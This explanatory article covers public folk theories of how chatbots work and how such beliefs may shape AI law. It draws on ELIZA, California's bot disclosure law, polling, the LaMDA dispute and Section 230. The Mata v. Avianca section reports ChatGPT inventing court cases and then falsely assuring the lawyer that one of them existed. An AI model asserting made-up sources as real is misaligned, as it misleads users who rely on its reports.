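# Folk theories of how chatbots work and their influence on AI regulation

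## What a folk theory is and how a chatbot works

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to people in ordinary language. Chatbots in the 1960s matched a user's words against rules a programmer had written. Those of 2026, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that learn from a huge amount of text to predict the next piece of text. Their makers then train them further to answer and act as intended. About half of American adults (49%) use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

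Few of these people have studied how the programs work, but most have some idea. Some believe that programmers wrote the chatbot's rules or answers in advance (the script theory). Others believe that it finds existing answers in a database or on the web (the search theory), or that it only continues text with likely words, like a phone's autocomplete (the predictor theory). Still others believe that it has aims, understanding or a will of its own, and acts on them (the agent theory).

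Lawmakers and courts have had to decide whether chatbots must disclose that they are machines, who is liable when they do harm, how old their users must be, and whether to ban some of them. People's beliefs about how chatbots work may influence which rules they want. Someone who thinks a programmer wrote a chatbot's answer might want the programmer punished, and someone who thinks the machine has a will might want it locked up. But something else might cause both the belief and the preference, or the two might be unrelated.

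### Folk theories and mental models

A folk theory is an informal belief about how a system works. People form it from use, hearsay and comparison, and then reason with it. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, an interview study of how Michigan households ran their heating, Kempton (1986) called such beliefs "folk" because a group shares them and picks them up from everyday life. They are "theories" because they cover many similar cases, yield predictions and guide what people do. A mental model, the usual term in studies of human-computer interaction, is the inner picture of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do. The terms overlap so much that *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) treats them as near-synonyms.

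Kempton's case shows how a false belief can be useful. A home thermostat is a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace always runs at the same rate. Many people think of the thermostat as a valve, like a tap or a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the heat come faster. From his own interviews and two other small studies, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of this view.

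The valve theory is wrong about how a thermostat works, but people who hold it often set the dial sensibly. They turn the heat up in cold weather, which many draughty houses do need. They also correctly expect a lower setting at night to save fuel, though the reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman's husband correctly understood the thermostat as a switch, but concluded that turning the heat down at night saves nothing, since the furnace would have to warm everything up again. He made this mistake because he had no theory of heat loss. People who hold the valve theory also adjust the dial more than they need to, and sometimes forget to turn it back down.

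A mistaken theory of how chatbots work can still lead to correct predictions. A user who thinks a chatbot follows a script expects it to refuse a forbidden request tomorrow if it refused it today. A user who thinks it works like a search engine expects better answers on well-documented subjects than on obscure ones. Both are usually right, so daily use seldom exposes the mistake. These theories are less reliable in law, because liability depends on who wrote something, who could have prevented it and who knew about it, which are facts about the inside of the system and the company around it.

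Experts have folk theories too. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation, whoever gives it. "Stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique of very large models and their data, and "a blurry JPEG of the Web" began as an analogy with file compression. According to Lin, these phrases become folk theories when people detach them from those arguments and use them as complete descriptions of the systems.

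### How a chatbot of 2026 produces an answer

Developers start by collecting text such as web pages, books and computer code, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They strip out menus, duplicates and some of the offensive material, then feed the rest to a model whose internal numbers, called weights, are random at first. The model's task is always to assign a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far.

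Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Introduction* (2026), a set of teaching slides, uses the sentence "The cat sat on the ___". A model might give "mat" a probability of 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11, which leaves 0.29 for everything else in its vocabulary. Suppose the training text actually continues with "floor". The standard measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, here −ln 0.19, or about 1.66. Had the text said "mat", the error would have been only 0.89. The training program then shifts the weights a little, so that "floor" becomes more probable after words like these, and moves on to the next token. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the whole objective in one line: find the weights Θ that maximise

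Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ),

where uᵢ is the token at position i and k is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account. Nobody enters facts by hand, but a model that predicts well what follows "The capital of France is" has in effect acquired one.

The program writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text, over and over. If it always took the most probable token, it would choose "mat" every time. Usually it draws at random according to the probabilities, so "mat" comes up about 41 times in 100. This is why the same question can get different answers. Developers can make the most probable tokens more or less likely with a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.5, "mat" is about 4.7 times as likely as "floor", instead of 2.2 times.

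A model at this stage continues documents. If someone types in a question, it may add three more, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions followed by good responses. In the next step, preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score new answers, and more training moves the chatbot towards answers that score well. For mathematics and code, a checking program can do the scoring, giving plus one for a correct result and minus one for a wrong one. Lin stresses that all this training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. The chatbot therefore has no separate layer of politeness that could be removed to recover a neutral original.

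The company then builds a product around the model, using code that Van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. Before the user's first message, the harness inserts a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions about tone, role and limits. It may also add notes from earlier conversations, which the company stores outside the model. The model's weights do not change while people chat. Filters may check the model's input and output.

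If a question calls for recent or specialised information, the harness can run a search. It turns the question into one or more queries, fetches candidate passages, ranks them and pastes the best into the text that the model is about to continue. The model then writes an answer that can draw on those passages, often with links. The model can also use other tools by producing text in a fixed format that the harness treats as a command, such as to run a calculation, open a web page or fill in a form. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the common pattern as a loop of thought, action and observation, which can repeat many times without a person stepping in. A language model that carries out tasks in this way is called an AI agent.

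The loop makes a large difference. Lin reports that a language model that could query scientific databases scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Each step was still next-token prediction, but the predictions were now connected to the databases.

### What each theory gets right and wrong

The script theory is wrong that people write out a chatbot's replies. OpenAI's glossary defines machine learning as a way for computers to learn "rather than being programmed step by step". But the same glossary points readers to the company's Model Spec, a written account of how its models ought to behave, and every system prompt is a script of a sort. People can also decide how a chatbot treats a subject without writing each reply. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In the official app, it refuses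 questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or gives the party line. Part of that behaviour is in the model's weights and part comes from filters on the company's servers, and outside groups have trained much of it away.

People who hold the search theory have become more right over time, since many chatbots now do search. They are still wrong to think that the answer itself already existed somewhere. Even with a web page in its prompt, the model composes new text, and it can misstate the page. Without a search, the model has no store of answers, only its weights. Language models can still reproduce famous passages and boilerplate word for word, as Lin notes, and for those passages the idea of a lookup is close to accurate. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page that deals largely with privacy, therefore oversimplifies when it states that the models "do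 not store or retain copies" of their training data.

"It just predicts the next word" is literally true of each step, and it described most of what a raw model did in 2020. It now leaves out too much. A search result or the output of a program can change what the model would otherwise have written, and the text it writes can send an email. Preference tuning has also changed what "likely" means, so the probable next word is now closer to the one the company's raters would have rewarded than to the one that would have followed in text from the web.

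The agent theory is harder to judge. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and adjust, and many chatbots of 2026 fit that definition. A person who expects such a program to keep working towards a task, and to try another route when one fails, will predict its behaviour well. Lin would go no further, because the systems have no unified beliefs or intentions, no stable inner state and no consciousness, so words like "want" should stand only for carefully defined functions. Philosophers dispute parts of that view. However the dispute ends, the practical error is to infer from fluent first-person speech, which the makers trained into the system, that there is someone separate from the makers who could be held responsible for what happened.

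### One piece of advice, four culprits

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that her prescribed medicine makes her tired, and the chatbot advises her to stop taking it at once. She stops and becomes seriously ill. The four theories suggest different explanations of what happened.

| Theory | How the advice came about | Who seems to have done it | Remedy that seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Somebody wrote the line, or the rule that produced it | The programmer | Punish the programmer |
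| Search | The chatbot passed on what somebody else had written | The original author, and perhaps the company that passed it on | Treat the company as a publisher, or as an intermediary |
| Predictor | Likely words came out, with no check on whether they were safe | The company that released an unreliable product | Require warnings or a safer design |
| Agent | The chatbot chose to say it | The chatbot | Restrict the machine itself |

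These pairings are hypotheses about how people reason, and some are weak even in principle. The search theory, for example, leads to two opposite rules, since a publisher is responsible for what it prints and an intermediary mostly isn't responsible for what it passes on. In the United States, the distinction matters because of Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content that others supply. In *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI from the Institute for Law & AI, Maas explains that if courts liken a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may get some of that protection. If they see the chatbot as producing its own content, the maker may be liable for every false or harmful answer.

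The agent theory can also support opposite conclusions, either that the machine needs tight limits or that the company is not to blame because the machine did it. Air Canada tried something like the second argument after its website chatbot misinformed a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility and held the airline liable. Someone who holds the predictor theory could just as easily conclude that nobody should trust autocomplete with medical questions, and blame the girl or her parents.

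The advice might have come from forum posts in the training text, raters who preferred agreeable replies, a system prompt that asked for warmth, or a web page that the search tool fetched. The girl's age might have been in a stored profile that the harness never added to the prompt. Most of these possibilities involve decisions that the company could have made differently, so an accurate account of the mechanism draws attention to design, as the predictor theory does for a cruder reason. But that account would not determine how much safety to demand, or how much other users should give up for it.

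### From belief to rule, and other explanations

The suspected chain runs from a belief about how a chatbot works to a judgement about who controlled the outcome, then to blame, and finally to a preferred rule. Some evidence supports the early steps. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, found that some participants read flattering or authoritative replies as deliberate attempts to persuade them. The paper argues that such interpretations shape whether users blame the model, its designers or themselves. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* summarises a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, in which people with a computing background took a nonsensical reply for an error, while novices took it for an autonomous act and became uneasy about AI in general. The step from blame to a preferred rule needs separate evidence, because a person can blame a company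 and still oppose a new law.

Beliefs can also reach the law without passing through public opinion. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI distinguishes five stages at which a comparison can take hold:

- It can steer invention and investment, as "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers interested in electric cars.
- It can decide which academic disciplines study a technology's effects, and with what tools.
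- It can put an issue on the political agenda or keep it off.
- It can frame the choice of policy once the issue is there. To describe AI systems as products suggests product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development.
- It can guide the drafting of statutes and the reasoning of judges, who often extend old law to new things by analogy.

Such effects can be limited. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "virus" put more weight on public-health measures, but most of them still favoured law and order.

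It is also risky to infer a belief from someone's wording. Lin finds folk theories in publishers' rules on AI. For example, Lin argues that a warning from the publisher SAGE that models could reproduce chunks of existing text reinforces the picture of a lookup table. But the warning is true, and someone who understands language models precisely could have written it. The same caution applies when judges and legislators call a chatbot a product or a predator.

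Several things other than beliefs about how chatbots work could produce the same pattern. The most obvious is dislike of technology companies. In the Pew survey, 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly, and a person with that distrust may want strict liability whether they believe the chatbot searches, predicts or schemes. However, distrust can also make people wary of regulation. In the same survey, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI, so at least 26% distrusted both.

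Party seems a weaker explanation, at least for whether people want AI regulated at all. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats support regulating AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that the two parties were equally worried but had different views on regulation, so party may matter more for who should regulate and how.

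Support for more AI regulation is too broad to come from any single belief about how chatbots work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little about AI. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey in which the most popular answer, that chatbots look up responses in a database, drew 45%. People with quite different beliefs about how chatbots work must therefore be asking for more regulation, though those beliefs could still influence which regulation they ask for.

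Fear for children may explain much of the reaction to cases like that of the 15-year-old. A parent who hears the story may immediately want an age limit, which is compatible with all four theories.

Finally, views on regulation may shape folk theories, instead of the other way round. People who already want companies to pay have a reason to say the company wrote the chatbot's answer, and companies have a reason to prefer whatever description costs them least. Maas notes that social media firms long resisted the label "media company" and called themselves technology companies, with the rules for each label in mind.

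Behaviour alone will not reveal which explanation is right. One of Kempton's informants, Bill, firmly believed the valve theory, but he sometimes avoided turning the heat up high because he thought it sinful. At those times he used the dial just as someone with the correct theory would. A survey that asks about beliefs and policies on the same day has a similar weakness, because it can show that the two are correlated but not which came first. An experiment in which random groups read different descriptions of the same chatbot can provide better evidence, as long as the descriptions differ only in the mechanism and do not also make the company look more careless or the child more vulnerable.

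## Scripted chatbots and the first disclosure rules, 1966 to 2022

The script theory, which some people still apply to today's chatbots, was once roughly correct. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, which most histories count as the first chatbot. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a large shared computer, and the program typed a reply built from a list of rules that Weizenbaum called a script. His best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who turns most of what a patient says into a question.

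### How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me".

1. The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. It finds "you".
2. It tries the patterns that the script lists under "you". One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits, so the program cuts it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
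3. It fills in a template that belongs to this pattern, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The 3 stands for the third part of the sentence, so the reply is "What makes you think I hate you".

The program would treat "It seems that you fax me" in exactly the same way, because no step involves the meaning of the verb.

Some refinements made the conversation less monotonous. The program ranked keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I", so the program could output "Who in particular are you thinking of" instead of repeating the sentence back. If the same pattern matched again, the program used the next template. If it found no keyword, it typed a stock phrase such as "Please go on", or returned to something the user had mentioned earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about 50 keywords.

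The script theory is slightly wrong even for ELIZA. In one reply, Weizenbaum wrote "What makes you think I", but the user supplied "hate". Still, he could trace any reply to a line of his script, which nobody can do with a language model. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team ran the original code again after some 60 years. With the 1966 script, the code reproduced Weizenbaum's published conversation except in two places.

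### The ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine. In the most famous story about the program, which Weizenbaum (1967) recalled in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, she asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. Other early users told ELIZA intimate details about their lives, according to 99% Invisible's podcast episode *The ELIZA Effect*. In a 1976 book, quoted by Korducki on History.com, Weizenbaum wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

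The ELIZA effect is the tendency to attribute understanding or feeling to a program because of what it writes, even when people know how simple it is. Weizenbaum thought that this impression came mostly from the users' own assumptions. If a therapist answers a remark about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users assumed the same about the program, which made them feel heard.

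"Delusional" may be too strong a word for this. Weizenbaum wrote in his 1967 paper that people about to use DOCTOR were told to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and stay in that role, so some of the confiding was what he had asked for. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term "ELIZA effect", later found that many users avoided questions they knew would make the program talk nonsense. Those users evidently had a fair idea of how it worked and preferred to keep the conversation going. The secretary may have made her request because she felt the program understood her, or simply because she did not want her boss to read what she typed.

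Some users made a different mistake. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* paper reported that a few had been "very hard to convince" that no human was typing the replies. This differs from knowing that it is a program and still sensing a mind in it, and the two mistakes call for different remedies. Weizenbaum gave no figures for either, but he sketched experiments, including one on what people come to believe about a program when they know from the start that it is a machine. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager 2024) argues that ELIZA was meant as a platform for such research, but that Weizenbaum never did it. The effect therefore entered the debate about AI on the basis of anecdotes.

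Weizenbaum opened the 1966 paper by predicting that once someone explains a program's inner workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer moves it from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. His secretary's behaviour and his own later career are at least awkward for that view. He understood ELIZA's mechanism as well as anyone, yet he became a prominent critic of AI who wanted to keep machines from making some decisions. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and also knew how such programs worked, called Weizenbaum's position moralistic and incoherent. They disagreed about people and about what computers ought to do, and better knowledge of keyword rules would not have settled their disagreement.

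### What customers expected of service bots

By the 2010s many companies were using scripted chatbots to answer customers. A typical bot recognised the subject of a question and returned an answer that staff had prepared. To study how customers pictured these programs, researchers in Norway asked 16 people to use two customer-service bots, recorded their screens and interviewed them (Ordemann, Skjuve and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding how chatbots work*). The participants drew on two kinds of mental model, one based on people and the other on technology. The researchers worried about the first kind because a customer who treats a bot like a human employee may expect it to handle a request as well as an employee would, and scripted bots often couldn't.

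The way people typed suggests that such habits were common. In a related study, Ordemann, Skjuve and Følstad found that most participants wrote to service bots in full sentences instead of keywords, used "I" and "you", and added polite remarks. This doesn't prove they believed in a mind at the other end. From the 1990s on, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and others concluded from experiments that people apply social rules to computers automatically, even while knowing that computers have no feelings. Someone who holds the script theory may still type "please" to a bot out of habit.

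Weizenbaum had expected people to revise their picture of a program if it failed them badly enough. He suggested that a user at first explains away odd replies, perhaps even by crediting the program with more subtlety, but replaces the whole picture when the excuses become too strained. *What Makes Users Trust a Chatbot for Customer Service?* (2018), the Norwegian study in which 13 users described their experiences, gives some support to the idea that failures matter. Users' trust depended partly on how well a bot interpreted their requests and how good its advice was, but also on how human it seemed and how it presented itself. A company that made its bot more humanlike could therefore gain trust but also raise expectations, leaving users more disappointed when the bot couldn't handle a request.

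When the researcher Andrea Guzman interviewed people about the voice assistants on their phones, they generally understood that they were talking to technology and not to a human. But some felt that they were talking to the phone itself, and others to an assistant separate from the phone. This difference matters for blame, because a person who hears a separate assistant could blame it instead of the phone's maker. Interviews with a dozen or so people can show that these views exist, but not how common each one is.

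### California's bot law

In 2018 California passed a law about the simpler of the two mistakes Weizenbaum had described. *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 2019, counts an automated online account as a bot if software, and not a person, produces all or "substantially all" of its activity. The law applies when someone uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California and intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity. Whoever uses the bot must also intend to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law imposes no duties on online platforms or web hosts.

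The law is much narrower than a general duty to disclose. A shop whose bot passes for an employee but gives truthful delivery dates probably does nothing illegal, and neither does a chatbot that offers friendship without selling anything. The lawyers' association ABTL (2019) noted that a customer-service account might not count as a bot if an employee takes over after a few automated questions, because the law does not define "substantially all".

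The law was based on the belief that the danger lay in mistaking a program for a person. Steptoe's *No Bots About It*, a law firm's briefing, traces it partly to fear of election interference, such as Twitter bots that posted fake news. The legislators were mainly thinking of bots posing as members of the public, which could make a product or a candidate look more popular than it was. For that purpose, it doesn't matter how the program composes its messages. The definition would cover an account run by ELIZA as well as one run by a language model, and a legislator could support it while holding any of the four folk theories, or none.

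A notice can correct a user's mistaken belief that a chatbot is human, but Weizenbaum's secretary already knew she was talking to a program. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, similarly objects to relying on labels because users may still sense a mind in a system they know is artificial.

Later legislators misremembered how convincing scripted programs had been. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) analysis supported a bill to extend the disclosure duty to all bots, whatever their purpose. The bill was held in committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) page. The analysis said it would have been "absurd" five years earlier to think that a chatbot could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. It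 said canned responses gave the old programs away. Yet even in 1966, some of ELIZA's users had been hard to convince that it wasn't human, and there would have been little reason for the 2018 law if nobody ever mistook a bot for a person. The committee was right that language models had made the problem worse, but its case didn't depend on the claim about older programs.

### Early polls on regulation

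Scherer (2017), in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation*, analysed a survey of 2,200 Americans that the polling company Morning Consult published in April 2017. It found that 71% supported national regulation of AI and 67% supported international regulation. But 21% had heard nothing at all about AI and another 27% had heard "not much". Together these two groups made up 48% of the sample, and only 29% of the sample did not support national regulation, so at least 19% supported it despite having heard little or nothing about AI.

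Scherer guessed that people more familiar with AI would be less keen on regulation, but the published results did not break down support by familiarity. The results by education are little evidence for his guess. Support for regulation was 70% among people without a college degree, 74% among college graduates and 70% among those with postgraduate degrees. Republicans (74%) and Democrats (73%) also hardly differed. Education is a poor measure of how well people understand AI, though, and having heard a lot about AI is not much better.

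Morning Consult came closer to testing folk theories when it asked whether various statements made people more or less likely to support AI research. The possibility that machines might become smart enough to control humans, which is the agent theory in its most alarming form, made 57% of respondents less likely to support the research. The possibility of mass unemployment, which doesn't require machines to have a will of their own, had nearly the same effect (51%).

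The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) ran an experiment as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans, published in 2019. People read a statement that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed, with the term chosen at random. The wording might have changed how much management people wanted if "robot" brings to mind a machine with a body and a will, while "AI" suggests software.

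The choice of term made no clear difference. The average agreement score was 1.49 for "AI", 1.46 for "AI and robots" and 1.40 for "robots", and these differences could easily arise by chance (p = 0.146). The survey was large enough to make a big effect unlikely, but within the margin of error, the true score for "robots" could be as much as 0.2 lower than for "AI", the opposite of what the frightening-robot idea predicts.

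Another experiment in the same survey makes it less likely that people simply treated the words as synonyms. GovAI asked people which of ten applications used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", again giving each person one term at random. The term affected the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search, virtual assistants and industrial robots. So these labels brought different things to mind, although the experiment used "robotics" and not "robots".

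The null result is therefore some evidence against the idea that public support for regulation depends on the picture a word calls to mind. But it is weak evidence about folk theories of mechanism, because nobody in the experiment read that the machine followed a script, predicted words or had aims. There was also little room for any wording to raise support, since 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots should be carefully managed and 6% disagreed. Those who agreed could have had a label, a licence or a ban in mind, and their beliefs about the technology might have influenced which they preferred.

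GovAI also found that people with experience of computer science or programming were 0.30 standard deviations more supportive of developing AI, after adjustment for age, income, party and other characteristics. This could mean either that understanding software makes people less afraid of it or that people who like technology learn to program. A degree in computer science or engineering made no clear difference of its own (0.05), which is hard to explain if knowledge simply increases support.

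### The dispute over LaMDA

The agent theory reached the news in 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, publicly claimed that LaMDA, a chatbot the company was developing, had become sentient, meaning it could have experiences of its own. Lemoine had far more technical knowledge than most of these respondents. Google fired him. Unlike ELIZA, LaMDA ran on a large language model, so nobody could answer Lemoine by pointing to the line of a script that had produced a particular reply.

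He was not alone. Public Citizen cites a Reuters report in which Replika, a companion chatbot company, said it got several messages almost every day from users who believed their chatbot was sentient. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, compared the belief to a belief in ghosts. The messages may have come from a tiny share of Replika's users, but the count also left out anyone who believed the same thing and didn't write in.

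Public Citizen saw the LaMDA affair as evidence that humanlike design can mislead even experts. One engineer's case cannot show how often that happens, but it does show that technical training doesn't always protect people from the agent theory. A California-style notice would not have changed his mind, since he knew that LaMDA was a program. Public Citizen instead listed design features that encourage people to imagine a mind, such as the pronoun "I", expressions of emotion, personal anecdotes and human faces, and suggested that companies should perhaps remove them.

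Public Citizen describes language models much as the predictor theory does, as systems that use statistics to produce plausible text without understanding any of it. A demand for safer design follows naturally from that view. But the group also campaigns against many other kinds of corporate abuse, and it might well have wanted to restrain these companies whatever it believed about their chatbots.

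## ChatGPT taken for a search engine or a text predictor, 2022 to 2024

Most people had their first conversation with a large language model after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The page looked like a search engine's, with a box for a question and little else. Within two months ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users, according to Morning Consult's March 2023 survey report, *Mistrust and Misunderstanding*.

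The first public version of ChatGPT could not search the web and composed every answer from its weights. But it was easy to assume that it found existing material and merged it into one reply, because for more than two decades people who typed a question into a search engine had received links to things somebody else had written. Microsoft encouraged the comparison with search engines by building the technology into its own, Bing, and Google did so by announcing a chatbot, Bard.

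Someone who takes ChatGPT for a search engine might expect some errors, since a search engine can find a page that is out of date, biased or wrong, but would not expect a source that never existed. Chirag Shah, who studies information-seeking at the University of Washington, told Morning Consult that users could detect an invented answer only by checking it by hand. With a list of links, they can compare sources as they go.

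Early on, only about a third of American adults trusted AI-powered search to give factual results, and 63% had at least some concern about its accuracy. They could still have thought of ChatGPT as a search engine, because people can distrust a search engine simply for returning bad results.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-documented case of someone mistaking ChatGPT for a search engine comes from a federal court in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned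 to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family. Judge Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) records Schwartz's testimony that he "falsely assumed" ChatGPT was "like a super search engine".

The order also quotes what he typed. He first told ChatGPT to "argue that" bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and received general statements without any cases. Then he typed "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". A search engine stops when it runs out of results, but a language model continues the text, and the most likely continuation of a request for cases is a case. Court opinions have a rigid format, so the model could produce plausible party names, a court, a volume and a page number without checking them against a list of real cases.

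One of the results, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", listed three real appeal judges, one of whom sat on a different court, and its docket number belonged to an unrelated case. The opinion began with the death of a George Scaria Varghese but then discussed an Anish Varghese, who had missed a connection to New York because his flight was overbooked. Castel called the opinion's legal analysis "gibberish".

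Schwartz's brief went to the court on 1 March 2023, signed by a colleague, Peter LoDuca. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz couldn't find "Varghese" either, but he took ChatGPT for a search engine. He recalled thinking, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," and supposed that the decision might be unpublished or difficult to get. Weizenbaum had expected much the same of ELIZA's users, who would explain away odd replies before giving up their picture of the program. When Schwartz did become suspicious, he asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, although ChatGPT could not look the case up. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases.

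Schwartz was explaining himself to a judge who might punish him, so he had a reason to make his mistake sound sincere. Castel found it "highly dubious" that Schwartz still couldn't imagine in May that the cases were invented, after both Avianca and the court had failed to find them. The prompts are better evidence, because Schwartz typed them before anybody had complained. "Show me more cases" fits the theory that he took ChatGPT for a search engine, but people don't usually ask a search engine to "argue that" something is true. He may never have had one consistent picture of the program.

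In June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to every judge whom the fake opinions named as an author. He sanctioned them for bad faith, not for misunderstanding ChatGPT. He could impose sanctions on his own initiative only for bad faith, so sloppy research alone would not have been enough. LoDuca had signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited, and later falsely told the court that he was on vacation. Schwartz had concealed his failure to find "Varghese" and had described ChatGPT as a "supplement" to research that he had not done. Castel wrote that there was nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, and that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

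In *Whodunit?*, a student article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Pearson uses Schwartz's mistake to argue that the law should shield AI users from liability for negligence. He reasons that they cannot be expected to foresee the errors of a technology that even its makers don't fully understand. Those who use AI to cause harm intentionally or recklessly would remain liable. The shield would probably not have helped Schwartz, given the finding of bad faith. It would protect someone who sincerely believed ChatGPT was a search engine and repeated an invented accusation on a blog, but the person accused could not then hold that user liable for negligence.

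### Section 230 and the search comparison

American chatbot companies have a financial interest in having their products compared to search engines, because Section 230 shields online services from liability only for other people's content. If a search engine displays a defamatory sentence from a website, the injured person can sue the author but usually not the search company. If a chatbot composes the sentence, there may be no other author to sue.

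In February 2023 the US Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*. As Howe explained in *Not, like, the nine greatest experts on the internet*, the question was whether Section 230 protects platforms when their algorithms recommend other people's content to particular users. Justice Neil Gorsuch contrasted this with AI, which he said now "generates poetry" and polemics, something that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and "is not protected". Those verbs come from the statute, which uses them to describe software that a protected service may provide. They fit a search engine, and might also fit a chatbot that finds and summarises a web page, since a summary is a kind of digest.

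Gorsuch followed the remark with "Let's assume that's right", so he was setting up a question about Google's algorithms. The Washington Examiner presented the remark as a statement of the law, under the headline *AI chatbots aren’t protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*. The Court later resolved the case without deciding how far Section 230 reaches.

In the Stanford HAI article *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson argued that a company might keep a plausible claim to immunity from liability by designing its system to piece together other people's text, as Google does in the snippets under its search results. The more a company trains a model towards its own preferences, the weaker that claim becomes. The law could therefore reward companies for doing less to make their models safe.

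Losing Section 230 would not automatically make a company liable. Henderson considered a terrorist group that uses a chatbot to recruit members. A victim would have to show that the company knew about this particular use, and the company could answer that the group had got round its safeguards. The First Amendment might also protect the output, partly because users have a right to receive information. (A Florida court later faced the question of whether a companion chatbot's output is speech.)

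The courts have mostly avoided the search comparison. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update*, a law firm briefing from April 2026, found that plaintiffs were suing over product design, negligence and defamation, and that judges often dealt with these claims without discussing Section 230. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* identified no court that had explicitly extended Section 230 immunity to generated text. It discusses *Wolf River*, in which the plaintiff alleges that the AI Overview Google places with its search results contained claims that no source had made. Users of that page receive generated text together with links to other people's pages, so whether it is a search engine has no single answer.

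*Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026) discusses *Bouck*, a dispute over AI tools that Meta offers to advertisers. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court held that Meta could lose its immunity if evidence showed that the tools had played a significant role in making the ads unlawful. The ruling suggests that judges might ask the same question about chatbots. To answer it, they would have to find out what the program contributed to a particular text, and a general comparison with search wouldn't help much.

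### From "stochastic parrots" to autocomplete

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published a paper that gave the predictor theory its slogan by calling language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They argued that these models string words together according to patterns in their training text, without any reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves, much as ELIZA's users had done. They mainly recommended that developers weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before building ever larger models, and that they select and document their training text with care.

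People soon repeated the phrase without those recommendations. In December 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked on Twitter that he was a stochastic parrot and so were his readers. "Autocomplete", a word phone users already knew, became the everyday version.

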